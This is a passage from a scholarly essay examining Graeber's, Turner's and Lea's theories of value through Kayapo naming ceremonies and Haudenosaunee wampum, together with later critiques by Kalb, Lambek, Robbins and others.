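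Turner's conclusion also risks being circular. If village splits are the only evidence that dominance is stronger than beauty, then the strength of dominance cannot explain why villages split. He and Graeber explain the quarrels slightly differently. Graeber blames rival leaders. In his late lecture *Beauty and the Beast*, which is also in the book, Turner says that young men's age sets usually led the breakaways, and he connects the breakaways with the strain of living under the authority of older men and in-laws. He reports in his 2003 paper that in Kayapo stories, the splits mostly result from quarrels over women.

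The lecture does suggest a way to test the idea. Turner argues in it that naming ceremonies counteracted villages' tendency to split, so villages that held more of them should have stayed together longer. But Vanessa Lea, an anthropologist based in Brazil who began fieldwork with the Kayapo in 1977, found that people could suspend a ceremony at any point if trouble broke out. Villages with many ceremonies might therefore be the ones that were already getting on well.

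### Lea's alternative: names belong to Houses

Lea (1996) disagreed with Turner about who owned the names. In *Eavesdropping on a Crossed-Line between the Manambu of Papua New Guinea*, she argues that names and heirlooms belong to what she calls Houses, groups whose members trace their descent through women. She says each House has its own position in the village circle, in relation to the path of the sun, and has members in more than one village. People must marry outside their own House.

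The possessions of a House could be very specific. One House might own the right to eat a certain part of a tapir, and Lea points out that the portions together make up the whole animal. Women inherited the right to keep certain animals as pets. Some Houses stored the gourd rattles dancers needed. An "owner of odds" could claim the extra bird when someone brought an odd number of fledglings home from the forest.

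Turner rejected this account, insisting that only individuals, not households, could own heirlooms and pass them on. He and Lea could interpret the same events differently. A girl belongs to her mother's House, so if her father's sister gives her a name, the name leaves the father's House, which seems to support Turner. But Lea reports that the Kayapo also lend names and take them back, so the gift may be a loan.

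We would learn more if the girl grew up and gave the name to her brother's daughter, who belongs to yet another House. If nobody objected, names would probably belong to the people who bear them. If her father's relatives demanded the name back, Lea would probably be right. Lea found that people disputed who owned names and heirlooms, and cited a name's earlier bearers in the same House as evidence. Such arguments would make little sense if groups had no claim.

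Turner knew the Kayapo for half a century, while Lea had spent nearly two years with them in all, according to Melatti's review of her later book on the subject. But Lea had focused her research on names and heirlooms from the beginning, so the length of their fieldwork does not settle the matter. *Name rituals and acts of feeling among the Kayapó (Mebengokre) (2003)* takes a position between the two. It treats the House as central to Kayapo thinking because naming ceremonies reorganize relationships there, rather than because the House is a permanent group with its own identity.

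The dispute matters to the theory of value because it is about where a name's importance comes from. For Turner, the value of a beautiful name came from the huge effort the village put into the ceremony. Lea, in *Substantiating the ancestors of an Amazonian Indigenous people in Central Brazil*, describes names and heirlooms as something closer to a soul, which the living receive from their ancestors. The two explanations are compatible up to a point. Lea agrees that a naming ceremony needs the whole village, because the songs, objects and roles belong to many different Houses. An ancestor's name would also soon lose its importance if nobody made the effort to hold ceremonies for it.

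Some heirlooms are harder to fit into Turner's scheme. Lea was told that when the Kayapo first killed a white man, the killer took the man's red hat, and the right to wear one became an heirloom that several people later claimed. Other Houses acquired songs and names from prisoners of war. The hat fits Graeber's broad definition of value, because people evidently thought the act of taking it was important, but its value did not come from two cycles of raising children.

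Lea also gives women a more important place. If the things every ceremony requires pass through women, it is misleading to place women at the edge of the village while men run its center. Lea (1994), in *Gênero feminino Mebengokre (Kayapó)*, begins with Tuíre, a woman who became famous for holding a machete to the neck of a director of the power company Eletronorte at a protest meeting in Altamira in 1989. One woman's courage at a protest cannot show how much say women had in ordinary village politics, and membership of an important House is not the same as the right to make speeches. Turner's evidence about who spoke in the plaza still stands. But Lea makes it harder to accept that women's only contribution was work for which other people took the credit.

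### What later anthropologists made of the model

Cesar Gordon has worked since 1998 with the Xikrin, who speak the same language as the Kayapo. In *An ongoing conversation*, Gordon (2017) admires Turner for connecting in one model the household, the age grades and the ceremonies, which other anthropologists might have studied separately. But he thinks Turner played down what beautiful names did for the people who had them. A family needs many relatives to hold a naming ceremony, and those same relatives can help it keep political office and wealth.

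Turner had pointed out that a common man could become a chief. Both statements may be true, and counting the chiefs and other villagers who had beautiful names could show how much the names mattered. If about half of all villagers had them but nearly all chiefs did, then young people took the place of their elders in the hierarchy much more than poorly connected families took the place of well-connected ones.

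Gordon also thinks Turner missed that the Kayapo idea of beauty rests on the belief that a good social order needs differences between people, not only ranks. This fits Lea's account of the tapir, which no House could have eaten whole. Gordon adds that Turner paid too little attention to violence. In one Kayapo myth, two brothers kill a ferocious giant bird, which is how people get their feather ornaments. Gordon concludes that the Kayapo see beauty as coming from violence and as always liable to return to it. This would explain better than Turner's model does why the young man in the plaza expected beautiful people in particular to run wild.

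Other anthropologists have used the model outside Kayapo villages. Oakdale (2016), introducing a journal issue in Turner's honor, describes Jessica Jerome's research in a poor neighborhood of Fortaleza, in northeastern Brazil. Older women there won respect by cooking and caring for others and looking after their courtyards. They stayed away from public meetings on health care, where officials went by different values, because they risked losing the standing they had at home. Oakdale points out that they were choosing their audience. A Kayapo son-in-law had much less choice, because his in-laws and neighbors could recognize him in only one plaza. He could join the other young men in leaving to found a new village, but he would then have to find elders, or become one, before his children could receive beautiful names.

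## Wampum: shell beads as money, as speech and as peace

Wampum, a kind of shell bead from northeastern North America, passed between people who did not agree about its worth, whereas a Kayapo chief chanted for people who largely agreed about the worth of a chant. In the seventeenth century, Dutch and English colonists spent wampum as money, while the Haudenosaunee, also called the Iroquois, used the same beads to console mourners, pass on names and make treaties. Graeber wrote a chapter on wampum in his 2002 book. Unlike Munn and Turner, he had done no fieldwork with the people he described. He relied on missionaries' reports, colonial records and later studies, and some of his statements need correcting.

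### Beads, cloth and beaver pelts

Wampum beads are small cylinders made from shell, white from the whelk and purple from the hinge of the quahog clam. Bruchac (2018), in *Broken Chains of Custody*, describes two old belts whose beads averaged a quarter of an inch long and half as wide. Algonquian-speaking peoples on the coast, especially around Long Island Sound, made most of the beads. They drilled the holes with stone bits until European traders brought iron nails and awls, which made the work much faster. The Haudenosaunee lived inland, in what is now upstate New York, and had to get their beads from others. They were a league of five nations (the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca) until the Tuscarora joined in the early 1720s.

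Graeber writes that scholars disagree on whether anything that could be called wampum existed before 1500. In *Wampum*, Jemison, Jacobs and Galban put the age of some belts at up to 1,000 years. Single beads and large woven belts may have different histories. Bruchac reports that people drilled cylindrical beads before Europeans arrived, but she describes belts as common in the 1600s and 1700s.

Europeans came for beaver pelts, which hatmakers at home wanted. Jonas Michaelius, a minister in Manhattan, wrote in 1628 that a trader without knives, beads or wampum could not come to terms with the Indians, according to a University of Notre Dame history of colonial currency. Coastal peoples then sold beads to the colonists for cloth and other goods, and the colonists used the beads to buy furs from the Haudenosaunee and other inland peoples, according to an American Heritage account that draws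 on the anthropologist Lynn Ceci. Graeber adds that the colonists forced coastal peoples to make beads in bulk and, after largely exterminating those peoples, made the beads themselves.

The colonists had few coins, so they also paid one another in wampum. According to court records from the Dutch colony of New Netherland, a man avoided military service in 1655 by giving a substitute 70 guilders in wampum and a pair of shoes. Some people dyed white beads to pass them off as the more expensive dark ones, according to Gentle (2016). Graeber says that purple beads were worth twice as much as white ones. Adriaen van der Donck, whose 1655 description appears in the New Netherland Institute's *The Dutch Among the Natives*, says they were worth only one and a half times as much, so the rate probably varied. Graeber contradicts himself about when wampum stopped being legal tender. He writes in his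 main text that colonial governments accepted it until the middle of the eighteenth century, but in a note that the English colonies had stopped by about 1654.

People still often call wampum "Indian money". Shuptar-Rayvis (2026) traces this mistake to the colonists' own use of wampum as money. The Seneca historic site Ganondagan explains in *Wampum* that Native peoples traded the beads before Europeans came, but that wampum became a currency only after colonists settled. Graeber also found no evidence that Indians used wampum to buy things from one another, even those who lived closest to the colonists.

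### Calling a council

The Onondaga keep the League's central fire, and their leaders still use wampum to call the other nations to a Grand Council. According to Jemison and colleagues, the Onondaga tie a short string of wampum to a wooden stick and cut a notch in the stick for each night until the meeting. They give the stick to a messenger, who is called a runner because messengers once had to run.

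In the past, the runner stopped at the edge of the woods outside the village and lit a fire so people inside would see the smoke. The chiefs sent young men to bring him in. His hosts brushed the thistles from his body and the stones from his feet, and gave him water to clear his throat. Today the hosts still say the words about brushing him off, but they no longer brush him.

The runner first greets the chiefs and the clan mothers, who are the women who lead the clans. He then greets the ceremonial leaders, the other men and women, and finally the children. He announces what the council will discuss and how many nights remain until it meets. His hosts ask him to step aside while they talk it over. If they agree to come, they call him back, and their speaker accepts the message and wishes him a safe journey.

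The hosts keep the stick. In the old days, they broke off a notch each night. On the day of the meeting, they carry it to Onondaga and return it with another speech. The council begins only when every invited nation has returned its stick.

Almost everything in this procedure is spoken, and a good runner could have memorized it. The wampum showed that someone entitled to send the message had given it to him. According to the Niagara Falls Exchange's *Wampum beads*, people would not have taken a runner seriously without it. The wampum also gave the invited nation something to bring back. If the Onondaga had sent only words, they would have had to rely on the runner's report to know who had accepted. The French missionary Joseph-François Lafitau wrote in 1724 that when someone made a proposal by word of mouth alone, the Indians let it drop as if nobody had raised it.

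At treaty councils, speakers laid down a string or belt with each argument. An envoy might place a treaty belt over a chief's shoulders, and the chief could shake it off to refuse the treaty. If he accepted, each side kept belts as a record. From time to time, Haudenosaunee elders took their belts out of a chest, passed them around and repeated the words that went with each one, while boys from chiefs' families listened. William Johnson, a British colonial agent, adopted the practice and told his Native allies that the wampum before him was "the body of my words".

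The beads were also valuable, which made it harder to offer them lightly. Lafitau noticed that the Haudenosaunee began to give Europeans smaller and poorer belts when the Europeans did not give proper ones in return. But Graeber mentions in a note that people who had no wampum could give hatchets, beaver pelts, or even plain sticks as a promise of wampum to come. People still had to give something, but it did not have to be shell, which supports his view that the act of giving mattered more than the material.

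### Consoling mourners and giving names

Haudenosaunee tradition traces wampum to Hiawatha, who wandered in grief after losing his family. In the version in the newspaper Indian Time (2019), he lit a fire outside an Oneida settlement, hung three strings of wampum on a pole and repeated the words of condolence. He later joined a man known as the Peacemaker, and they approached Thadodaho, an Onondaga sorcerer whose body had become monstrous. They offered him thirteen strings, each with a song, and one of his deformities disappeared each time. Once he was human again, he became the keeper of the League's wampum.

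The League repeats these acts when a chief dies. Under the rules in *Condolence Strings* (Tehanetorens, 2017), the council stops for ten days. The Mohawk, Onondaga and Seneca are the Elder Brothers, and the Cayuga, Oneida and Tuscarora are the Younger Brothers. The side that has not lost a chief comes to console the other. Its speaker presents strings one at a time, each with its own words. He uses one to wipe the tears from the mourners' eyes, another to open their ears and another to clear their throats. Graeber counts thirteen strings, but the wampum maker Wampum Shop lists fifteen.

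The League could install a new chief only after this. He received the dead man's name, which was also the title of the office, and the wampum that went with it. Graeber explains that each clan had its own stock of names and passed them on when the holders died, so in a sense the same chiefs sat in council from one generation to the next. The Huron, who lived farther north, had a similar custom. They hung a collar of wampum around a man's neck, and if he did not shake it off, he took on the dead man's name and duties to the family.

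Graeber borrows an idea from George Hamell to explain why the mourners needed beads as well as kind words. Peoples across the eastern woodlands associated crystals, shells and other bright things with life and light, while grief left a person in darkness and silence. A bright string would therefore have suited the words that came with it. This is plausible for shell, but it cannot be the whole explanation if sticks could temporarily replace beads. Jemison and colleagues also mention oral histories in which people used eagle quills and elderberry shoots before they had shell beads.

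People could use wampum to start a war as well as to end one. When someone died, a clan's leading woman might send a wampum belt to a war chief, who would raise a party to capture a replacement. The bereaved family decided whether to torture the captive to death or adopt him. If they adopted him, they could hang wampum around his neck and give him the dead person's name.

Relatives of a killer could also offer wampum to the victim's family to prevent revenge. The usual amount was five fathoms, or thirty feet, for a man and ten fathoms for a woman. Lewis Henry Morgan, a nineteenth-century American anthropologist, described the gift as a confession and a request for forgiveness, which the family could refuse and send someone to avenge the death. The fixed amount made clear what a sincere apology required, but it was not a price that entitled the killer to escape revenge.

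### Hidden money and displayed adornment

In the chapter before the one on wampum, Graeber asks why so many peoples have made money out of things they also wore as jewelry, such as gold, silver, shells and beads. This is puzzling if, as he thinks, money and jewelry give their owners opposite kinds of power.

Money is generic, since one dollar is as good as another. Its owner could use it in many ways, and other people cannot tell which. Graeber connects this with the habit of hiding money, as Marx's hoarder does when he buries his gold. While the gold stays buried, the hoarder keeps the power to buy anything, but he loses that freedom as soon as he spends it.

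Adornment is particular, and people wear it to be seen. A king who covers himself in gold shows how others have treated him so far, which encourages them to bring him more. Graeber calls this a persuasive power, because the king gets others to act without acting on them directly. Similarly, people want a famous heirloom partly because others went to great lengths to get it. Unlike money, whose power depends on what its owner may do in the future, adornment gets its power from what people have already done.

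Graeber's main example comes from the kingdom of Imerina in Madagascar, where people in the nineteenth century wore beads or silver chains when they prayed for wealth. If the prayer succeeded, the ornaments could become a charm with the power to attract wealth regularly. People usually wrapped the ingredients of charms in silk or put them in a horn or box, so Graeber infers that they also hid these ornaments, which would have changed from adornment into a hidden power.

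Wampum gives Graeber an answer to his question about money. Traders can buy the beads in bulk, as interchangeable goods. Someone can then sew them into a unique pattern, and later cut the threads to get ordinary beads again.

Graeber admits that neither kind of power exists in a pure form. People lock jewelry in safes, and rich people find ways to let others know how much money they have. The distinction is most useful for tracing how people use one object in different ways.

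### From the chest to the council and back

Graeber follows an imaginary bead around 1675. An Algonquian craftsman on Long Island makes it, and it becomes part of a plain white belt that his people give to a Dutch official as tribute. Colonists in New Amsterdam and New England use the belt as money for a while. An English trader then gives it to a Seneca man for a beaver pelt. By then nobody remembers the earlier exchanges or has a reason to. Graeber's date is a little late for the Dutch part, since the English had taken New Amsterdam in 1664, but the bead might have been several years old.

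The belt now goes into a chest or pouch in a longhouse, the large house where a group of related women lived with their families. Graeber describes stored wampum as a potential for political action. When someone has something important to say, the women of the longhouse weave plain beads into a patterned belt. A speaker shows the council the new belt and says what it means. Afterwards, the owners usually take it apart and reuse the beads. If the words were important enough, they keep the belt whole, and its value depends on what people said and agreed when they gave it.

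One of Bruchac's two belts supports this account of reuse. Its beads, four of them glass, vary so much in size, shape and wear that the makers seem to have collected them from several places, perhaps from older belts. The belt was probably made by the Abenaki, an Algonquian-speaking people, so it is only indirect evidence of what the Haudenosaunee did.

Graeber's two categories do not fit wampum perfectly. A Haudenosaunee family with a chest full of wampum could not use it to buy dinner from the neighbors. They could use it to make peace or commission a raid, so it gave them a power to act, but it was not money in the colonists' sense. Displayed belts also differed from a king's gold, because they were meant to make people think about an agreement rather than about the person displaying them. Bruchac points out that belts were not personal garments, even when a speaker draped one over his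 shoulders.

Following Morgan, Graeber also writes that the Haudenosaunee seldom wore wampum as everyday decoration. Bruchac reports that Native people across the region wore it in their hair and on their ears, necks and wrists. Her account is not specific to the Haudenosaunee, so it does not directly contradict his, but he may have missed an ordinary use of the beads that was neither money nor politics.

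His account of women is more reliable, though incomplete. He says that women wove the belts but that men did nearly all the exchanging, except for the wampum that went with names. The Niagara Falls Exchange adds that every clan mother, like every chief, has her own string as a certificate of office. The string passes to her successor, so wampum represents women's authority as well as men's.

### What the beads were worth

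The bead colors are the best evidence that wampum's price and its meaning were different things. Colonists paid more for purple beads because they were rarer. The Haudenosaunee associated white beads with peace and health, and dark ones with grief and war, so the beads that expressed what they valued most were the cheaper ones. If the Haudenosaunee had adopted the traders' scale, we would expect them to have ranked purple above white.

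The difference persisted long after colonists stopped spending wampum. In 2009 the auction house Sotheby's advertised Bruchac's two belts and valued them at $15,000 to $30,000 each. One was the probable Abenaki belt, and the other, which had five white diamonds on a purple background, came from Kanesatake, a Mohawk community in Quebec. A dealer had acquired the Kanesatake belt around 1910, after the chief who cared for it died, and sold it to the anthropologist Frank Speck. In 1913 Speck bought two more Kanesatake belts from the dealer for $100 and resold them for $200.

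Haudenosaunee representatives asked for the belts back, and Bruchac did research to support their claim. Sotheby's insisted that nobody could tell which nation a wampum belt came from, and offered to sell both belts for $60,000. The representatives were reluctant to pay because buying the belts might imply that someone had once had the right to sell them.

A 94-year-old Mohawk chief named Tekarihoken recognized the Kanesatake belt from a photograph and explained that the Five Nations had sent it to Kanesatake in the late 1600s as a promise of lasting peace and of help in times of trouble. The five diamonds stood for the five nations. Someone who knew the usual symbols might have guessed that the belt recorded an alliance, but would not have known who had made it or what they had promised. This supports Graeber's point that the patterns helped people remember words but could not replace the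 elders who knew them. It also counts against a claim by William Fenton, a leading scholar of the Iroquois on whom Graeber often relies. According to Bruchac, Fenton had insisted in the 1970s that tribal leaders could not tell one belt from another. The belt returned to Kanesatake in 2017.

When the Haudenosaunee delegates saw the belts at Sotheby's, the Mohawk chief Charlie Patton spoke to the belts. He told them "your value is not in money, it is in the spirit that you carry", and asked them to persuade their holders to let them go. Graeber would probably see this as fetishism, as he did with famous armshells. But Bruchac reports that many Haudenosaunee and Algonquian people regard wampum belts as living beings, so Graeber's explanation would meet the same objection here as it did with the Trobriand ancestors.

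Abenaki representatives wanted the probable Abenaki belt back, even though Tekarihoken did not recognize it and Bruchac could not discover where its first known collector had obtained it. Graeber traces the value of a preserved belt to the particular agreement that people remember through it, but nobody remembered an agreement connected with this belt. Its value to the Abenaki must have rested on something more general, such as knowing that their ancestors had once made agreements over belts like it.

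## Graeber's single account of value and its critics

All three senses of value apply to wampum. Colonists gave the beads a price, the Haudenosaunee distinguished the meaning of white beads from that of dark ones, and belts stood for a peace that people thought worth keeping. Graeber believed that the three senses belong together far more generally. In his 2005 chapter, he wrote that this would require people to have some system for deciding what is important, from what they like for breakfast to what they owe one another and how they want to be remembered. An anthropologist would also have to show how people act on that system, which Kluckhohn had not managed to do.

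### What the cases have in common

| Case | Main work | Token | Audience | How the token measures | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage work | Paid work, counted in hours | Money | Anyone who buys and sells | Exact proportion | Employers, in Marx's account |
| Gawa | Growing food, feeding visitors, building canoes | Kula shells | People around the kula ring, including strangers | Rank, with unique shells at the top | Men with famous names, and partly their wives |
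| Baining | Gardening and raising children | Food given to others | Family and neighbors | Hardly at all | The people who did the work |
| Mount Hagen | Gardening and raising pigs | Pigs given away in a moka | Other clans | Greater and lesser names | Men who give the pigs |
| Kayapo | Raising and teaching people | Names, heirlooms, speeches and chants | The village | Having or not having; rank | Elders, especially men |
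| Haudenosaunee wampum | Weaving belts, speaking, making agreements | Belts and strings | Councils, mourners and allies | Mostly unique belts, with fixed amounts after a killing | Both sides of an agreement |

In most of these cases, people work in one setting and win recognition in another. Graeber included this in his summary of the theory and added that women and younger people often do most of the work but have little access to the public recognition. The Kayapo and Mount Hagen cases fit this description best. The Baining case fits it poorly, because the people who grew the food also gave it away, and food eaten the same day can hardly serve as a token.

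"Recognition" also means something different for each audience. The people listening to a Kayapo chief judge him in person, whereas someone who buys the carpenter's table pays its price and may never learn who made it.

The Gawan, Kayapo and Baining cases only weakly confirm the theory, because Munn, Turner and Fajans developed their ideas while studying these peoples. Mount Hagen and wampum are better tests, since most of the people who described them were studying other questions.

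### From three senses to one

Graeber never set out his argument as a list of steps. The reconstruction below uses the example of a student working for a diploma.

1. An action gets its meaning from its place in something larger. An evening spent on an essay means something to the student because it counts toward a degree, and because other people study other subjects or do not study at all. This is value in the linguistic sense, applied to actions instead of words.
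2. Nobody can see the larger whole all at once, so people need something they can see, hear or hold to represent an action's place in it. The student receives a diploma.
3. People compare these tokens and want them for themselves. The student gives up several years of wages for her diploma, and employers rank it above or below others. This is value in the economic sense.
4. The token represents what people hold important. A diploma stands for learning, so people who respect diplomas also hold that learning is worth pursuing. This is value in the sociological sense.
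5. People who seek the token carry out the actions it represents, and so maintain the whole that gave those actions their meaning. Students who want diplomas keep universities going.

Graeber starts from actions, which already have a purpose. Step 1 therefore avoids his own objection to Saussure, that people can understand a difference without wanting anything.

Step 4 is the weakest. The student may want her diploma only for the salary it brings, and employers may use it only to reduce the number of applications they have to consider. People would still compare diplomas and compete for them, but none of them would have to believe that learning is good. In Kluckhohn's terms, steps 1 to 3 can explain why people desire a diploma, but not why anyone thinks it desirable.

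Graeber's work on useless jobs makes this difficulty worse. A lobbyist who considers his work pointless still receives a large salary, which marks the work as important. Graeber could answer that this is fetishism, since the lobbyist pursues the token for itself and has forgotten what it should represent. That describes the lobbyist fairly, but Graeber would then be conceding that economic value and people's values can differ.

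The cases therefore support the claim that the three senses of value are connected because people who compete for tokens also argue about what deserves them. They give less support to the stronger claim that the senses are one thing. Graeber often called value and values "refractions of the same thing", which is vague enough to fit either claim.

### Society as an imagined audience

In his 2013 essay, Graeber argued that the larger whole in step 1, "society", is simply the audience of the person pursuing a form of value, so it leaves out everyone whose opinion she never thinks about. In his earlier book chapter, he gave the example of anthropologists and the janitors who clean their buildings. Members of each group mostly do not care what the other group thinks of them.

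People mostly imagine this audience, but they see it gathered in one place at funerals, graduations, weddings and games. The British anthropologist Edmund Leach had argued in the 1950s that the clans and ranks in anthropologists' diagrams were also largely imaginary, and that people made them real briefly in rituals, such as dividing up a sacrificed ox. It was less clear why people needed to imagine them, and Turner's answer, as Graeber presents it, is that people need an arena in which others can recognize what they have done. This would explain why the Kayapo kept describing villages with two halves long after the halves had separated.

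### Many arenas, and politics over what value is

Gawans who wanted fame sought it mainly through the kula. People in a modern city can seek recognition in universities, sport, fashion, religion or art, each of which has its own audience. Graeber took from the sociologist Max Weber the idea that members of such groups compete with one another for their group's kind of esteem, while the groups compete over whose kind of esteem should count.

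Daniel Wolk, whom Graeber cites, illustrates this with German student dueling societies in Weber's day and street gangs in twentieth-century Chicago and Los Angeles. In both, a young man who felt insulted challenged his rival and fought him with a blade. But the students, many of them aristocrats, were preparing for high posts in the civil service, and their societies made their kind of honor one of the most respected in Germany. Most Americans despised the honor that gang members fought over. Since the fights were similar, the difference in prestige must have come from the groups' standing in the wider society.

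The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described academia, art and politics in a similar way, as "fields" in which people compete for different kinds of capital. Graeber found this useful for explaining how some people keep others out of a field. But he objected that Bourdieu made every field look like a market of competing individuals, and that he could not explain why anyone wanted to enter a particular field.

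Turner held that the highest stake in politics is the power to decide what value is, rather than the power to get more of it. Graeber concluded that politics is always about the meaning of life. This is an exaggeration, since council members who argue about where to put a sewer may agree completely on what it is for. His claim is more plausible for disputes over what schools should teach or whether a forest is worth more than a mine.

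People move between arenas every day without feeling much contradiction. Graeber explains this by comparing arenas to games. Football fans who care about the result do not ask why most players may not use their hands, and they need not believe the rule is built into the universe. His other example is the Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students assigned to play guards soon began to abuse students playing prisoners, though everyone knew the prison was not real. This is weaker evidence than he thought, because recordings later showed that the experimenters had encouraged guards to be tough.

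Priests and scientists insist that what they say is true, which is odd if belief matters so little. Graeber calls this "the ontological gambit", in which people claim a special grasp of reality to raise their own arena above its rivals. He expected such claims to be rarer where few arenas compete. In Madagascar, he and other anthropologists had met mediums who made up lists of spirits as they went along. Rane Willerslev reported that the Chukchi of Siberia often did not know or care which spirits received their sacrifices. The Trobriand experts who talked to Mosko were much more definite about what spirits do. This does not clearly count against Graeber, because Trobrianders have lived alongside Christian missionaries, and therefore a rival arena, for over a century.

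### Metavalues and infravalues

A metavalue is a standard for choosing between values. Graeber thought people often do without one, since most balance work, family and politics without an explicit rule. He used "infravalue" for something people need in order to pursue other things but do not usually treat as an end, such as food, health, cooperation or efficiency. The same thing can be an infravalue for one person and an end for another, as when a surgeon takes pleasure in operating well.

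Graeber argued that infravalues often turn into metavalues, and his main example is efficiency. Free-market economists say they do not judge what people want and only study how to provide it efficiently. Graeber drew on research by Horacio Ortiz, which *Value as theory* (Otto and Willerslev 2013) also describes. Ortiz studied professional investors at a French multinational who bought securities backed by loans and other assets. They said they were creating value in an efficient market, and mostly regarded their work as a technical matter outside ethics. But investors like these helped decide who could borrow money and on what terms, and therefore which plans other people could carry out. They were using efficiency to choose between ends, though they believed they were only supplying means.

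Graeber saw the same change in state socialism. Governments argued that the need to guarantee everyone food, housing and health care justified limits on religious, political and artistic expression. But most people want food and housing so they can do other things.

Graeber also applied the idea to Britain after the 2008 financial crash. Although it was the banks that had failed, the government set out to make universities work more like markets. Students occupied buildings across the country, and Graeber reports that their first demand in every case was that education be recognized as a value in itself. This is a good example of a dispute over what value is. His explanation of the government's motives is less convincing. He thought allies of the financial industry attacked universities because people there might develop other ideas of value, but a government that had just rescued banks also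 had a financial reason to want students to pay more.

### Capital and compulsion

The most recent criticism is a Marxist one by Don Kalb, in his chapter *No Outside?*, which first appeared in 2024. Kalb objects that Graeber treats value as something people consciously choose, when Marx's "law of value" operates whatever they choose. For example, if a futon factory halves the time it takes to make a futon, its competitors have to catch up, cut wages or close, whatever their workers think is important in life.

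Part of this objection does not apply to Graeber. He agreed with Turner that people overlook much of what their work brings about, so he did not think they freely chose the world they ended up with. He also had an account of exploitation. Feudal lords and slave owners took goods directly and relied on force, and the people they robbed rarely believed their justifications. Employers and Kayapo elders gain indirectly, through what everyone treats as valuable, and Graeber thought this made their gains easier to accept.

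None of this explains why the slower futon factories close, because Graeber has no account of competition between firms. That is a serious gap in a theory that begins with Marx. Kalb proposes to study "value regimes", the mix of the pressures global capital puts on a place and the claims people there make in return. He agrees with Graeber that anthropologists should study value and values together, but he wants them to start from those pressures.

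Kalb also writes that none of Graeber's work anticipated the rise of the nationalist right. This is unfair to Graeber's 2005 preface about working-class supporters of George W. Bush. He argued that a truck driver's son from Wyoming had a small chance of becoming a millionaire, but almost none of becoming a human rights lawyer or a drama critic for *The New York Times*. In his view, such voters therefore resented the cultural elite more than the rich, and turned to religion and patriotism as rival standards of what matters. Graeber was writing only about the United States and did not predict an international movement, but he saw that the right was also fighting over what counts as valuable.

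### Whether anthropologists can have a general theory

Ton Otto and Rane Willerslev invited sixteen anthropologists to discuss value at James Cook University in Australia. Nearly all agreed that anthropology did not yet have a theory of value, but they disagreed about whether it should have one. The organizers could not agree either, so they published a debate instead of the usual introduction to the papers.

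Otto wanted a general theory and thought the most promising approach was Munn, Turner and Graeber's, which connected value with action. Willerslev compared anthropologists to guerrillas and argued that they do best when they use unfamiliar ideas from fieldwork to upset other people's theories. If they build a large theory of their own, he thought, they have to use concepts from European philosophy and economics, and they lose what makes fieldwork surprising. He complained that another contributor, Michael Lambek, had made an argument so general that it lost its force, since anthropologists already knew that there are many values and that all are connected to action.

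The same complaint applies to Graeber, because if every action can create value, it is hard to think of an observation that would prove him wrong. Otto replied that fieldworkers always bring some theory with them, and that Willerslev's belief that other peoples are radically different is also a strong theoretical assumption.

A more convincing reply would show that the theory has helped a fieldworker notice something. Otto and Willerslev (2013), in *Prologue*, describe how Morten Nielsen, drawing on Munn, studied young men building a road in southern Mozambique for Chinese employers. The men regarded their low pay as a handout and felt that their employers did not recognize them as proper people. They saw the work differently once they had earned enough to buy a bag of cement. It was the beginning of a house, which could help a man marry and gain standing as a citizen. An observer interested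 only in wages would have recorded the men's dissatisfaction, but Munn's idea that acts reach across time gave Nielsen a reason to look at the cement as well.

This shows that the theory can be useful, but not that it is true. Graeber ended his 2005 chapter by saying it remained to be seen which theories of value would prove most useful.

### Doing and making

Lambek's paper also makes a distinction that is a problem for Graeber. As Otto and Willerslev summarize it, Lambek follows Aristotle and Hannah Arendt in separating doing from making. Making leaves a product, such as a table, and people can choose between products by comparing their prices. The ethical value of doing has no common measure, so people have to use judgment. A carpenter can compare two job offers by their pay, but she can't use prices to decide whether to break a promise to a friend in order to finish a table.

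Lambek thinks that acts can still take a lasting form. People perform them, tell stories about them afterwards and preserve them in sacred words. In his view, a gift preserves acts of giving and accepting much as a commodity preserves labor. This value disappears if people stop repeating the words and stories.

Lambek did not discuss Munn, Turner or Graeber in this paper, and Otto and Willerslev consider his aims close to theirs. But Graeber and Turner describe raising children as production, with a surplus that elders can take. Under Lambek's distinction between doing and making, a father who comforts a crying child is doing something, and calling this production may treat family life like factory work.

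Graeber would answer that he meant the reverse. He regarded care as the most basic form of labor and thought capitalism perverse because it treats people as a means of producing wealth, when wealth should be a means of producing people. This answers the moral worry, but an act can still matter in itself, whatever kind of person it helps to produce. For example, the father would have been right to comfort his child even if the child had died the next day.

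Graeber could accept Lambek's distinction without giving up his theory, because many acts fit both of its categories. A Hagen woman who fed a pig fattened an animal that could go to another clan, but she also showed commitment to her husband, which could not be transferred.

### What "importance" means

Readers may also object that Graeber never properly defines "importance". If it is only another word for value, then defining value as the importance of actions is circular. If it is the share of creative energy that goes into something, as in Marx's version of the pie chart, then it is true by definition that people put most energy into what is most important. A share also requires a total, but Graeber says in a note that no society has a fixed sum of creative energy to divide up, because nobody works at the limit of their abilities all the time.

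The best reply is to stop treating importance as a single quantity. An observer can record how much time people spend on something, how much recognition they receive for it and whether they call it worthwhile. None of these measures defines the others, and they often differ. European care workers, for example, mostly feel useful but earn little. Graeber's theory is informative if it can explain such differences by showing who controls the tokens or who does the unseen work, but it is empty if any one of the measures counts as proof of importance whenever the other two are missing.

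The circle in which people work for a token that represents their work is less damaging. It is a loop in time, like a party that people attend because they expect others to come. Such a loop can sustain itself, but someone still has to explain how it began. The beginning is unusually well documented in the case of wampum. Colonists first accepted the beads because Native traders wanted them, and later also because other colonists would take them.

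### How plural values fit together

Otto and Willerslev write that Joel Robbins, another contributor to the 2013 collection, asked how far a society's values form one ordered whole, which he calls monism, and how far they remain in conflict, which he calls pluralism. He argued that most societies have both tendencies. Among his four examples, Hasidic Jews in Brooklyn were close to monism and the Urapmin of Papua New Guinea were strongly pluralist. Avatip, also in Papua New Guinea, and a town in the Russian Urals were in between.

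Robbins built on the French anthropologist Louis Dumont, who thought a higher value includes the lower ones and sets their limits. In Dumont's account of the Indian caste system, Brahman priests take orders from kings in politics, where power matters most, but rank above them in religion, where purity does. Purity is the higher value overall because religion concerns the whole cosmos.

Robbins claimed that no prominent anthropologist since Dumont had paid significant attention to values. In a footnote, he said he meant values in the plural, and that "value" in the singular was often a Marxist subject. Graeber objected that this brought back the division that he, Turner and Munn had been trying to overcome. He also quoted Dumont to show that Dumont had not fully accepted the division either.

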